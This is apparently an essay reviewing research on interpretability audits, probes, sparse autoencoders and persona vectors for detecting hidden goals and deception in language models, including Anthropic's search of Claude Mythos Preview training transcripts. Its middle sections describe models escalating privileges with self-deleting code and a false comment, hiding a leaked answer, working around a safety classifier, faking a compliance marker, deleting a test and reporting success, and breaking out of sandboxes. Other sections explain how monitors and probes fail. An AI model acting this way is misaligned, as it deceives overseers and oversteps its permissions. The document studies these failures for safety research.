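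The kind of behaviour also affects how easily an audit can find it. Flattery is visible in a model's ordinary answers, so an agent can find it by chatting, but Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a less capable model. Black-box methods also did badly in Taylor and colleagues' game partly because the rules let the red team train its models against them but not against white-box detectors. The probes might have done worse under other rules.

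Natural language autoencoders may have worked better than sparse autoencoders because agents can use text more easily than a list of features. In the 2025 model, the text mentioned reward-model bias directly, whereas an agent with a feature for chocolate in recipes still had to guess why chocolate mattered. This explanation fits the finding by Sheshadri and colleagues that activation oracles, which also produce text, were among the strongest white-box tools. But they tested the tools on different models and with a weaker auditing agent, so the comparison is only suggestive.

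### What a clean audit shows

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would catch 58% of such goals and never raises a false alarm, the remaining probability is:

(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

On the models that were hardest to audit, the tools had an average success rate of 22.2%. If an audit with that success rate found nothing, there would still be about an 8% chance that the model had a hidden goal. To bring that chance below 0.1%, the audit would have to catch about 99% of hidden goals.

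Repeating the audit would be of limited help because it would also produce more wrong guesses. At one success in 16 runs, ten runs would have about a 48% chance of finding the model's scepticism about regulation, but they would produce 100 guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues could identify the right guess because they had planted the behaviour, but the auditors of a real model would have to investigate every plausible one.

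The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the audit's success rate, which is measured on planted goals. Planted goals, like planted lies, may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because narrow training changes only a small, readable part of a model's activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues note.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability is unlikely to solve the problem of detecting deceptive models, though he had once believed it could provide highly reliable safeguards. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can give whatever answers its testers want, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. Nanda replied that people who make this argument overlook flaws in interpretability that are as serious as those in behavioural tests.

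Interpretability tools make errors because a network's concepts overlap and no method separates them perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how this disappointed researchers in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the features of the same model got different maps, and a feature that seemed to represent God could also be active on text that was merely awe-inspiring.

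Researchers also have no complete list of the concepts and goals in a real model, so they cannot measure what share of them a tool finds. Even a tool that made no errors could show only that the model lacks the things somebody searched for. Nanda asked how much of a model researchers would have to understand before they could rule out deception, and whether 99% would be enough.

One reply proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another commenter agreed in principle, but said that no explanation so far accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. A further reply disagreed with the proposal as long as "understanding" is used as loosely as it is now. The part researchers think they understand could still carry information they have missed, for example in the exact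 strength of each feature. Thousands of simple rules could also combine in ways nobody would predict from reading them one at a time.

Nanda was not very confident in this long-range forecast, and he allowed that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better. He also set a very high standard, suggesting a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability. His argument does not imply that a tool would be useless if it found only half of all hidden goals.

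### One layer among several

Nanda instead proposed combining imperfect methods. Developers could set traps for a model, inspect its activations, question several copies of it separately to look for inconsistencies, and have a second model read its chain of thought. He expected interpretability to be valuable mainly because its mistakes would differ from those of the other methods. A deceptive model would then have to evade all of them.

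Using two methods together helps more when they make different mistakes. If each catches half of all hidden goals, together they catch 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same goals.

The results from Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that different methods find different behaviours. They gave some agents summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through many test scenarios. These agents found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the chat-only agent. But they found another behaviour, concern for animal welfare, in 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agent. They also asked the model far fewer questions of their own. It may therefore be better to run several separate audits and combine the results than to give one agent every tool.

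Some methods may also get worse as models improve. Nanda thought reading the chain of thought would probably be more useful than interpretability in the near term. Other researchers replied that the models they worried about most might not write their reasoning in a readable form. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports signs of this in recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, interpretability will become more important as a layer of oversight, even if it gets no more reliable.

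### Amodei's 2027 goal and the change of priorities

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This is compatible with Nanda's argument, because a method that detects most problems can still miss some. But meeting the goal would not give developers the assurance they want from a clean audit, since the missed problems could include the most dangerous ones.

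The published audits still fall well short of that aim. Even on the models where white-box tools helped most, agents using them found the hidden behaviour in fewer than half of the runs on average, and these agents could also chat with the model. A more capable auditor might do better, and hidden behaviours are only one kind of model problem.

By then, both companies' interpretability teams had changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team announced that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of his influences. Anthropic had answered a specific question about the model's behaviour without fully explaining how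 the model worked.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work that could affect safety within about 18 months, especially monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize. Part of the reason for the change was that Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

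Finding the cause of a known behaviour is easier than showing that a model has no hidden goal, because investigators know where to start and can check their answer. For example, early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, a problem that people could notice without an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations with a natural language autoencoder and found that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it began to answer. They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

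## Signs of concealment during the training of Claude Mythos Preview

Hubinger argued in 2020 that developers should inspect a model during training, before it could learn to hide deception. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners. *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers searched training transcripts for features linked to deception and other faults, which they had never done on this scale. They also examined several sessions in which early versions of the model got around restrictions and seemed to hide that they had done so.

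### How the search worked

The search covered post-training, in which a model that can already predict text learns to act as an assistant. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, and each attempt at a task leaves a transcript. The researchers worked in five steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a post-training checkpoint, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
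2. They listed concepts that worried them, including deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour and distress. An automated system wrote pairs of contrasting texts for each concept, which the researchers used to find the matching features. They added other features that had stood out in individual transcripts.
3. At intervals during post-training, they sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each feature anywhere in each transcript.
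4. They flagged a transcript if this maximum fell in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
5. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, filtered the rest for worrying behaviour, and read the worst ones themselves.

Suppose the maximum for a deception feature is below 8 in 99% of the reference transcripts. The search would flag a new transcript if the feature reached 9 on a single word, but not if it stayed at 6 for a thousand words. Long transcripts also have more chances to cross the threshold.

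A rule that flags the top 1% of transcripts on each of 20 features would flag about 18% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99²⁰) if the features varied independently. Most of the selection therefore happens in the last step, the sorting, which depends on the transcripts' text. If a model deceived someone without leaving any trace in its text, a feature might flag the transcript, but the sorting might then discard it.

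Anthropic used the results to fix some training problems, but it never directly rewarded or penalized the model for its feature activations.

### What the features flagged during training

The researchers describe three of the many flagged episodes. In one, the model searched the computer's files for anything related to scoring its task and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.

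In another case, the model had to complete a task in a web browser and decided that its tools were inadequate. It found a program on the computer that let it run commands directly. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as it considered and used this workaround.

The last example looks much more innocent. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training environment had left out the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. While it considered emptying them, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as morally binding.

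A reader could have spotted the first two episodes from the model's commands. Anthropic was also running a text-only review, in which Claude Opus 4.6 summarized several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how worrying each summary was. This review found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It flagged about 0.2% of episodes because the model gained access it was not supposed to have, much as in the browser episode.

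Anthropic does not report how many problems the features found that the text review missed. The episode with the emptied files is the most likely example, because a summary of it would probably have described a sensible workaround, but it is also the episode in which it is least clear that the model did anything wrong.

### Concealment in internal coding sessions

The clearest cover-ups came from Anthropic's internal use of early versions of the model in Claude Code, its coding agent, rather than from training. Anthropic had made the first version available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review.

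In one session, the model needed to edit files it did not have permission to change. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and described the approach as "sneaky". It also designed the code to remove itself after running. In a code comment, it gave the harmless explanation that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean.

Features for backdoors and malware were active while the model composed its plan, and features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up. The verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, described the last step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

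In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It did not disclose this. It submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error around it, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

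No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, so Anthropic thinks the leak was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the margin of error.

A third session is harder to classify. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a script that would have switched off permission checks. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then wrote a version that left a place for the user to add the dangerous setting, with a comment explaining how. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the comment, although the comment mentioned none of these. The classifier blocked this version too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

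Anthropic says early versions of the model took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden, and then tried to hide them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. The company's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. These figures exclude anything the monitoring missed, and Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher where there is more opportunity for a cover-up.

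If one transcript in 100,000 contained a cover-up, a feature that flagged 1% of transcripts, including every cover-up, would flag about 1,000 transcripts for each real case.

### Thinking about a grader without mentioning it

In two training episodes, the verbalizer's text referred to a grader that the model never mentioned. A monitor reading the chain of thought would miss this kind of reasoning.

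The first task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its code it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" but never used the variable. The verbalizer's output on those tokens described a "compliance marker" meant for possible checkers and a trick to obscure the model's intent. Anthropic later wrote, apparently about this case, that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection.

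In the second episode, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion. At about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's text referred to a grader, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

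The system prompt had told the model that most of its reward would come from passing the tests, which makes the second result less surprising. As the model deleted the file, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for being graded. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer because its references to grading recurred across so many tokens, and suspects that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned a feature for grading. But the training method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does not require the verbalizer's text to be true. The researchers also did not test whether the unspoken thoughts about a grader affected the model's behavior.

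### Whether the internal signal came first

Features can serve as an early warning only if they lead people to a problem, instead of explaining one that people have already found. The episodes differ in this respect:

| Episode | How Anthropic found it | Did the internal signal come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring files, browser task and emptied files | Features flagged the transcripts | Yes |
| Code that removed itself | Not stated, but probably by monitoring internal use | Probably not |
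| Leaked answer | Not stated, but probably by monitoring internal use | Probably not |
| Blocked permissions script | A safety classifier blocked the model's action | No |
| False marker and deleted test | Not stated | Unknown |

The "probably not" entries are based on two statements by Anthropic. It says the most concerning behaviours emerged only through monitored internal use, and it describes the white-box work on the cover-ups as an analysis of transcripts it already had.

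Even in the first row, the warning came after each episode had ended, so it could help the developer change later training but could not stop the action.

In one of the two cover-up sessions, features for malware were active while the model was still planning. In the other, features for cheating were active before it submitted the leaked answer. A monitor reading activations live could have stopped both. But the model had also written "sneaky" in one session and explained its margin of error in the other, so a monitor reading only its text could have stopped them too.

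Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to its staff. Before then, training had shown loosely similar reward hacking, but the researchers could not tell what this implied about real use. The 24-hour review, which involved the interpretability team, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. A few dozen significant incidents followed, mostly involving early versions. In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model enough in long agentic sessions, where the worst behaviour occurred.

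### What a label such as "concealment" means

A feature labelled "concealment" may respond to the topic, as when a model reads about a con man, even if the model does not intend to conceal anything. This happens in practice, which is why transcripts in which the model was only reading or writing fiction had to be discarded.

The session with the self-deleting code is open to this objection because the model was writing code that exploited a weakness. A security engineer's honest report on the same weakness would probably activate features for backdoors and malware too.

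The feature activity in the leaked-answer case is harder to explain by topic alone. The instruction not to read the records was already in the model's context when it wrote the broad search, but the worrying features became active only when the answer appeared. At that same moment, however, the model started to write about what it had seen, so the text changed too.

In the session with the blocked script, the model's comment did not mention secrecy or evasion, so the features were not simply responding to words. But the verbalizer's text from when the classifier first blocked the model includes phrases such as "deferring the flag to the user is the right call", which suggest that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features show the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

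In its summary of the three sessions, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the active features indicate that the early versions were aware their actions were deceptive. This is a reasonable reading of the leaked answer, where the model's written reasoning supports it, but it does not fit Anthropic's own analysis of the blocked script.

A controlled comparison would help to establish what the labels mean. Researchers could compare the model removing temporary code because a user asked it to with the model removing the same code to hide a forbidden change. If the "concealment" feature were equally active in both cases, it would be detecting the removal rather than the intention. Anthropic reports no such comparison for the cover-ups.

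### What steering showed

Anthropic ran causal tests on a related problem, the model's overly aggressive actions. In one session, the model could not finish a job because it lacked the credentials. The user objected that it had done the job before, and the model then searched the system for credentials it had not been given. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points.

Both strengthening and weakening this feature made the model search less, whereas strengthening it should have made the model search more if the feature simply drove the behaviour. With the feature weakened, the model did not consider the search and tried ordinary methods. With it moderately strengthened, the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

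In other sessions, moderately strengthening similar features led to more misbehaviour, while strengthening them further led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness, and that the action has more influence on the model at low levels and the wrongness has more at high levels.

This seriously complicates a search that flags the highest activations. A model that is about to refuse may activate a "transgression" feature more strongly than one that is about to break a rule. The researchers would then have to read what the model did next to tell the two apart.

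The researchers also took real sessions that had ended in destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, and cut them off just before the action. They then steered the model and let it continue. Steering towards emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it think less before acting and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards a cautious or perfectionist character, had the opposite effect.

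Without steering, too, positive emotions were on average more active in the turns before a destructive action than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think. This sign comes before the harm and also seems to affect it. But Anthropic reports only average differences, so it is unclear how many destructive actions an alarm based on them would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The sign also points to carelessness rather than deceit.

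Anthropic reports no steering tests on the concealment features in either cover-up, so it remains unknown whether those features contributed to the behaviour or only accompanied it.

### The final version and later Mythos models

Anthropic changed the model's training several times with these incidents in mind. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The cover-ups were so rare that it is difficult to confirm they have stopped. If they still occurred once in a million transcripts, Anthropic would have to monitor about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

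The researchers also tested how post-training affected misbehaviour. They cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and had both the final model and the original pretrained model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common.

Features did little to explain these changes, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often shifted during training. In some cases a much simpler method worked. The researchers searched the training data for phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour and found examples that had reinforced it.

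In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change was based on how models had behaved.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic adopted a scoring method that addresses part of the problem with labels. An AI investigator uses interpretability tools to review each transcript from a set of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for states such as evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more requires internal readings that connect the state to a specific choice the model made, not just an active feature.

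*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, test awareness influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 35% of Mythos 5.1's. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The judge examines the readings to decide whether a state and a choice are connected, which is weaker evidence than changing the state and seeing whether the choice changes.

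Anthropic had run that kind of test on an early version of Mythos Preview. When the researchers steered the model away from recognising tests, it cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

The missing measurement matters because Mythos 5.2 otherwise looks much safer than its predecessors. Anthropic gave the models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computer environment), most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

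Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. The exception was Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model's ability to act covertly has also grown, but Anthropic still rates the misalignment risk as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively accepts that judgment. Repeating the sandbox scenarios while steering the model away from recognising a test would show how much of the drop to 3.1% depends on that recognition.

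## What happens to a detector when the model is retrained

Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoder for its Mythos Preview search on activations from one checkpoint and applied it to transcripts from throughout post-training. This works only if the features keep their meaning as training changes the model. Any developer that builds a detector on one version of a model and runs it on the next makes the same assumption.

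### How an update can break a probe

The probe in the earlier example has the weights 1.5, −2.0 and 0.5 and a threshold of 2.0. A dishonest answer with the activations (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) scores 2.8, so the probe flags it. If further training adds (2, 1.5, 0) to the activations on every text, the score stays at 2.8, because (1.5 × 2) + (−2.0 × 1.5) = 0. The change in the activations is large, but it is at right angles to the probe's weights, so it doesn't affect any text's score.

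If training instead lowers the first activation by 1 on every text, every score falls by 1.5. The answers keep their ranking, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the dishonest answer now scores 1.3 and the probe misses it. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would fix this.

A new threshold would not help if the retrained model began to lie in a different way. Suppose its new lies differ from its honest answers only by (2, 1.5, 0). The probe would give the new lies and the honest answers the same score. It would still catch the old kind of lie, so testing it on old examples would not reveal the problem.

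The direction that separates lies from honest answers can also rotate. Under simple assumptions about how the scores vary, an unchanged probe keeps a fraction of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle of rotation. That is 87% at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and nothing at 90 degrees.

### Probes that kept working and probes that did not

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured such rotations. He trained probes on four open base models, which had learned to predict text but not to act as assistants, to detect harmful requests. Both the harmful and harmless training prompts used alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied each probe unchanged to two models built from its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model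 that DeepSeek made by distillation, which is further training on text written by a stronger model.

The direction that separated unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probes' weights. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, so a developer can't judge a probe by measuring how far the direction has rotated.

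The thresholds transferred less well. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, the probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The AUROC on that set fell by at most 0.015, so someone who tracked only the AUROC would have missed the extra false alarms.

Results were worse in a broader test. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, built probes for four properties on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then kept the probes fixed while changing the models in twelve ways. Some changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The others were fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

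| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | 0.8% to 3.3% of cases | None of 840 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for a probe that detected personal data, 36% for one that detected harmful requests and 8% for one that distinguished requests a model should refuse from similar harmless ones. That last probe used the same set of prompts as Tsatsos's, and the distinction it tested seems to be unusually stable, which may explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies.

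Small changes in AUROC again hid larger losses. The harmful-request probe's median AUROC fell by 0.024, while its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points. In a check of only 12 cases, Duan also found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Most lie detectors read the response, so retraining may affect them more.

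The information had usually survived the update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tested a repair that needed no labels. He ran the old and new models on the same prompts, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

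None of these experiments tested whether a deception probe built on one frontier model works on the next. The probes detected other properties, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. The updates were also small compared with the long reinforcement learning that frontier models go through. Tsatsos considered including models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but the available ones had hardly changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, where 1 means the same direction, so any probe that worked on the base model would have worked on them too.

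### Sparse autoencoders on a changed model

A sparse autoencoder can fail in two ways after the model is updated. Its dictionary may no longer reconstruct the activations, or it may reconstruct them well but with features that no longer match their labels.

Researchers can easily measure reconstruction by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version and checking how well the model still predicts text. Tsatsos cites a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance on this measure, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version itself. But the same approach reconstructed activations poorly in an early version of Gemma 2B. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the original dictionary "effectively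 collapses" after CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is fine-tuned.

Changes in a feature's meaning are harder to notice. Tsatsos, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders from base models reconstructed chat models' activations only 7% to 8% worse, but that the features activated in different patterns, which they call feature drift. A "concealment" feature could therefore keep its number and label but respond to different text. A search like the one Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview would then flag different transcripts without any error message.

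Fine-tuning changes some features more than others. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features, and describes an attempt to predict that subset before training. If such predictions became reliable, a developer could first recheck the labels of the features expected to shift. An unexpected shift could then also reveal what training had taught the model.

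### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure such shifts along a few directions chosen in advance, each representing a character trait such as evil or sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that extracting a vector requires only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated system uses the description to write instructions that encourage the trait and others that suppress it. The model answers the same questions under both sets of instructions, and the persona vector is the average activation on the first set of answers minus the average on the second.

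Suppose the vector for evil, scaled to length one, is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the model's average activation on ordinary questions is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), its position along the vector is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.46. After fine-tuning, the average might be (1.0, 0.7, 0.1), which puts its position at 1.16. The average has moved 0.70 along the vector towards evil, and a developer can measure this shift before reading any of the model's answers.

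The movement correlates with misaligned behaviour, but it also occurs in some safe models. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on data that included risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A monitor that used only movement along an evil vector reached an AUROC of 0.939. It missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 25.5% of the safe ones.

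Developers can also use persona vectors to screen training data before training on it. They run the existing model on each dataset and check where the activations fall along each vector. For example, training on a dataset with unusually high values for dishonesty might make the model dishonest.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested this on datasets that taught Qwen3.6-27B seven false facts, each in two ways. The test used eight vectors that had perfectly separated examples of their traits on held-out data. One type of dataset had higher sycophancy readings than the other for all seven facts, but the difference in dishonesty was clear for only four and the difference in manipulativeness for only three. Readings for evil and callousness were higher for the other type, so someone using only the evil vector would have ranked the datasets in the opposite order. The paper also points out that this kind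 of screening can't flag the most important case, a dataset that causes a problem nobody anticipated.

Persona vectors may survive retraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that they form early in pretraining and persist, while later training changes how strongly the model expresses the trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly argues that the relevant directions exist before any misaligned training and that researchers can extract them in advance. This would help with updates to a single base model, but a new base model would need new vectors.

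### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did not choose their directions in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they studied an effect that Betley and colleagues had discovered earlier that year. Models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

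To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data.
2. They ran both versions of the model on 44 questions that tend to provoke misaligned answers, and calculated how much each feature's average activity had risen.
3. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the model with each one.
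4. They kept the ten that most strongly made the original model misaligned. Steering away from these features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several other features represented sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad answers strengthened the characters who would give such answers.

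The experiment most relevant to early warning varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. When 5% of the examples (300) were bad, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples was 25% for subtly wrong health advice and 75% for insecure code.

The internal signal appeared at a lower share of bad data than the misbehaviour did. Each mixture produced a separate model, so this does not show that the signal appears earlier in time. The model trained on 5% bad data had finished training and still passed the test. Its raised feature would have been a useful warning if the developer planned to add more data from the same source. If training was over, it could have been a false alarm, because the model might never have given a malicious answer.

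There is evidence that the toxic persona feature can reveal problems that the main misalignment test misses. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was easier than a real one would be, because they already had a misbehaving model and questions that exposed the fault. When they ranked features only by how much their activity changed on the training data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person reading the labels of those 100 features might well have noticed them, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could pick out the ones that mattered without already knowing the fault.

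Acting on the warning would have taken little retraining. Only 35 training steps on correct code reduced the misalignment score of a model misaligned by insecure code to 0.1%. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

### Comparing two versions directly

The comparison of GPT-4o with its fine-tuned copies worked partly because the fine-tuning was brief. After months of training, thousands of features might change for harmless reasons, and an autoencoder trained on the old version might have no feature for something the new version had learned.

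*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tries to exclude harmless changes in a model's features. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on bad data and another on good data from the same field, then ranks features by the difference between the two copies. If both datasets are medical, for example, shifts caused by medical text in general cancel out. The experiment is useful, but it requires a clean dataset for comparison, and a developer that suspects its new training data usually does not know which part is clean.

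A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, addresses the missing dictionary entries. It learns a single dictionary for both models and shows which features they share and which exist only in the newer one. Wang and colleagues recommend crosscoders for longer training, but the developer must train a new one for each pair of versions it wants to compare.

### Whether the alarm came before the misbehaviour

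Nghiem and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each model every ten training steps and measured how far the model had moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. They fitted a formula that predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven movements, using runs in which they had also measured the misbehaviour.

On datasets not used to fit it, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 2.0%, compared with 25.5% for the evil vector alone. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so in a sense they were early warnings.

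But early warnings were rare. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misbehaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run behavioural tests. The monitor needs one pass over 115 prompts and no generated answers, whereas a behavioural test has to generate answers and have another model judge them.

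They also checked that the monitor was not simply reacting to change. They trained some copies of each model on reckless stories about extreme sports and others on careful stories that answered the same prompts. In Llama, training on the careful stories moved the activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Across the four models, it wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints.

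The monitor was much less reliable outside the conditions in which they had fitted it:

- **A larger model.** A formula fitted on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the researchers refitted it on that model's own runs, it missed 16%.
- **A different training method.** When training changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, the AUROC was still 0.93, but the old threshold missed 22% of dangerous checkpoints. A lower threshold chosen afterwards would have reduced this to 9%.
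- **A misaligned starting point.** If the model was already misaligned when monitoring began, the monitor never raised an alarm. Refitting did not make it reliable.

The last failure matters most for a company that trains each model version from the previous one. The monitor measures change from a starting model, so it can miss a fault that the starting model already has.

### Five releases in 111 days

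In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The gaps between releases were 45, 39, 21 and 6 days, or about 28 days on average.

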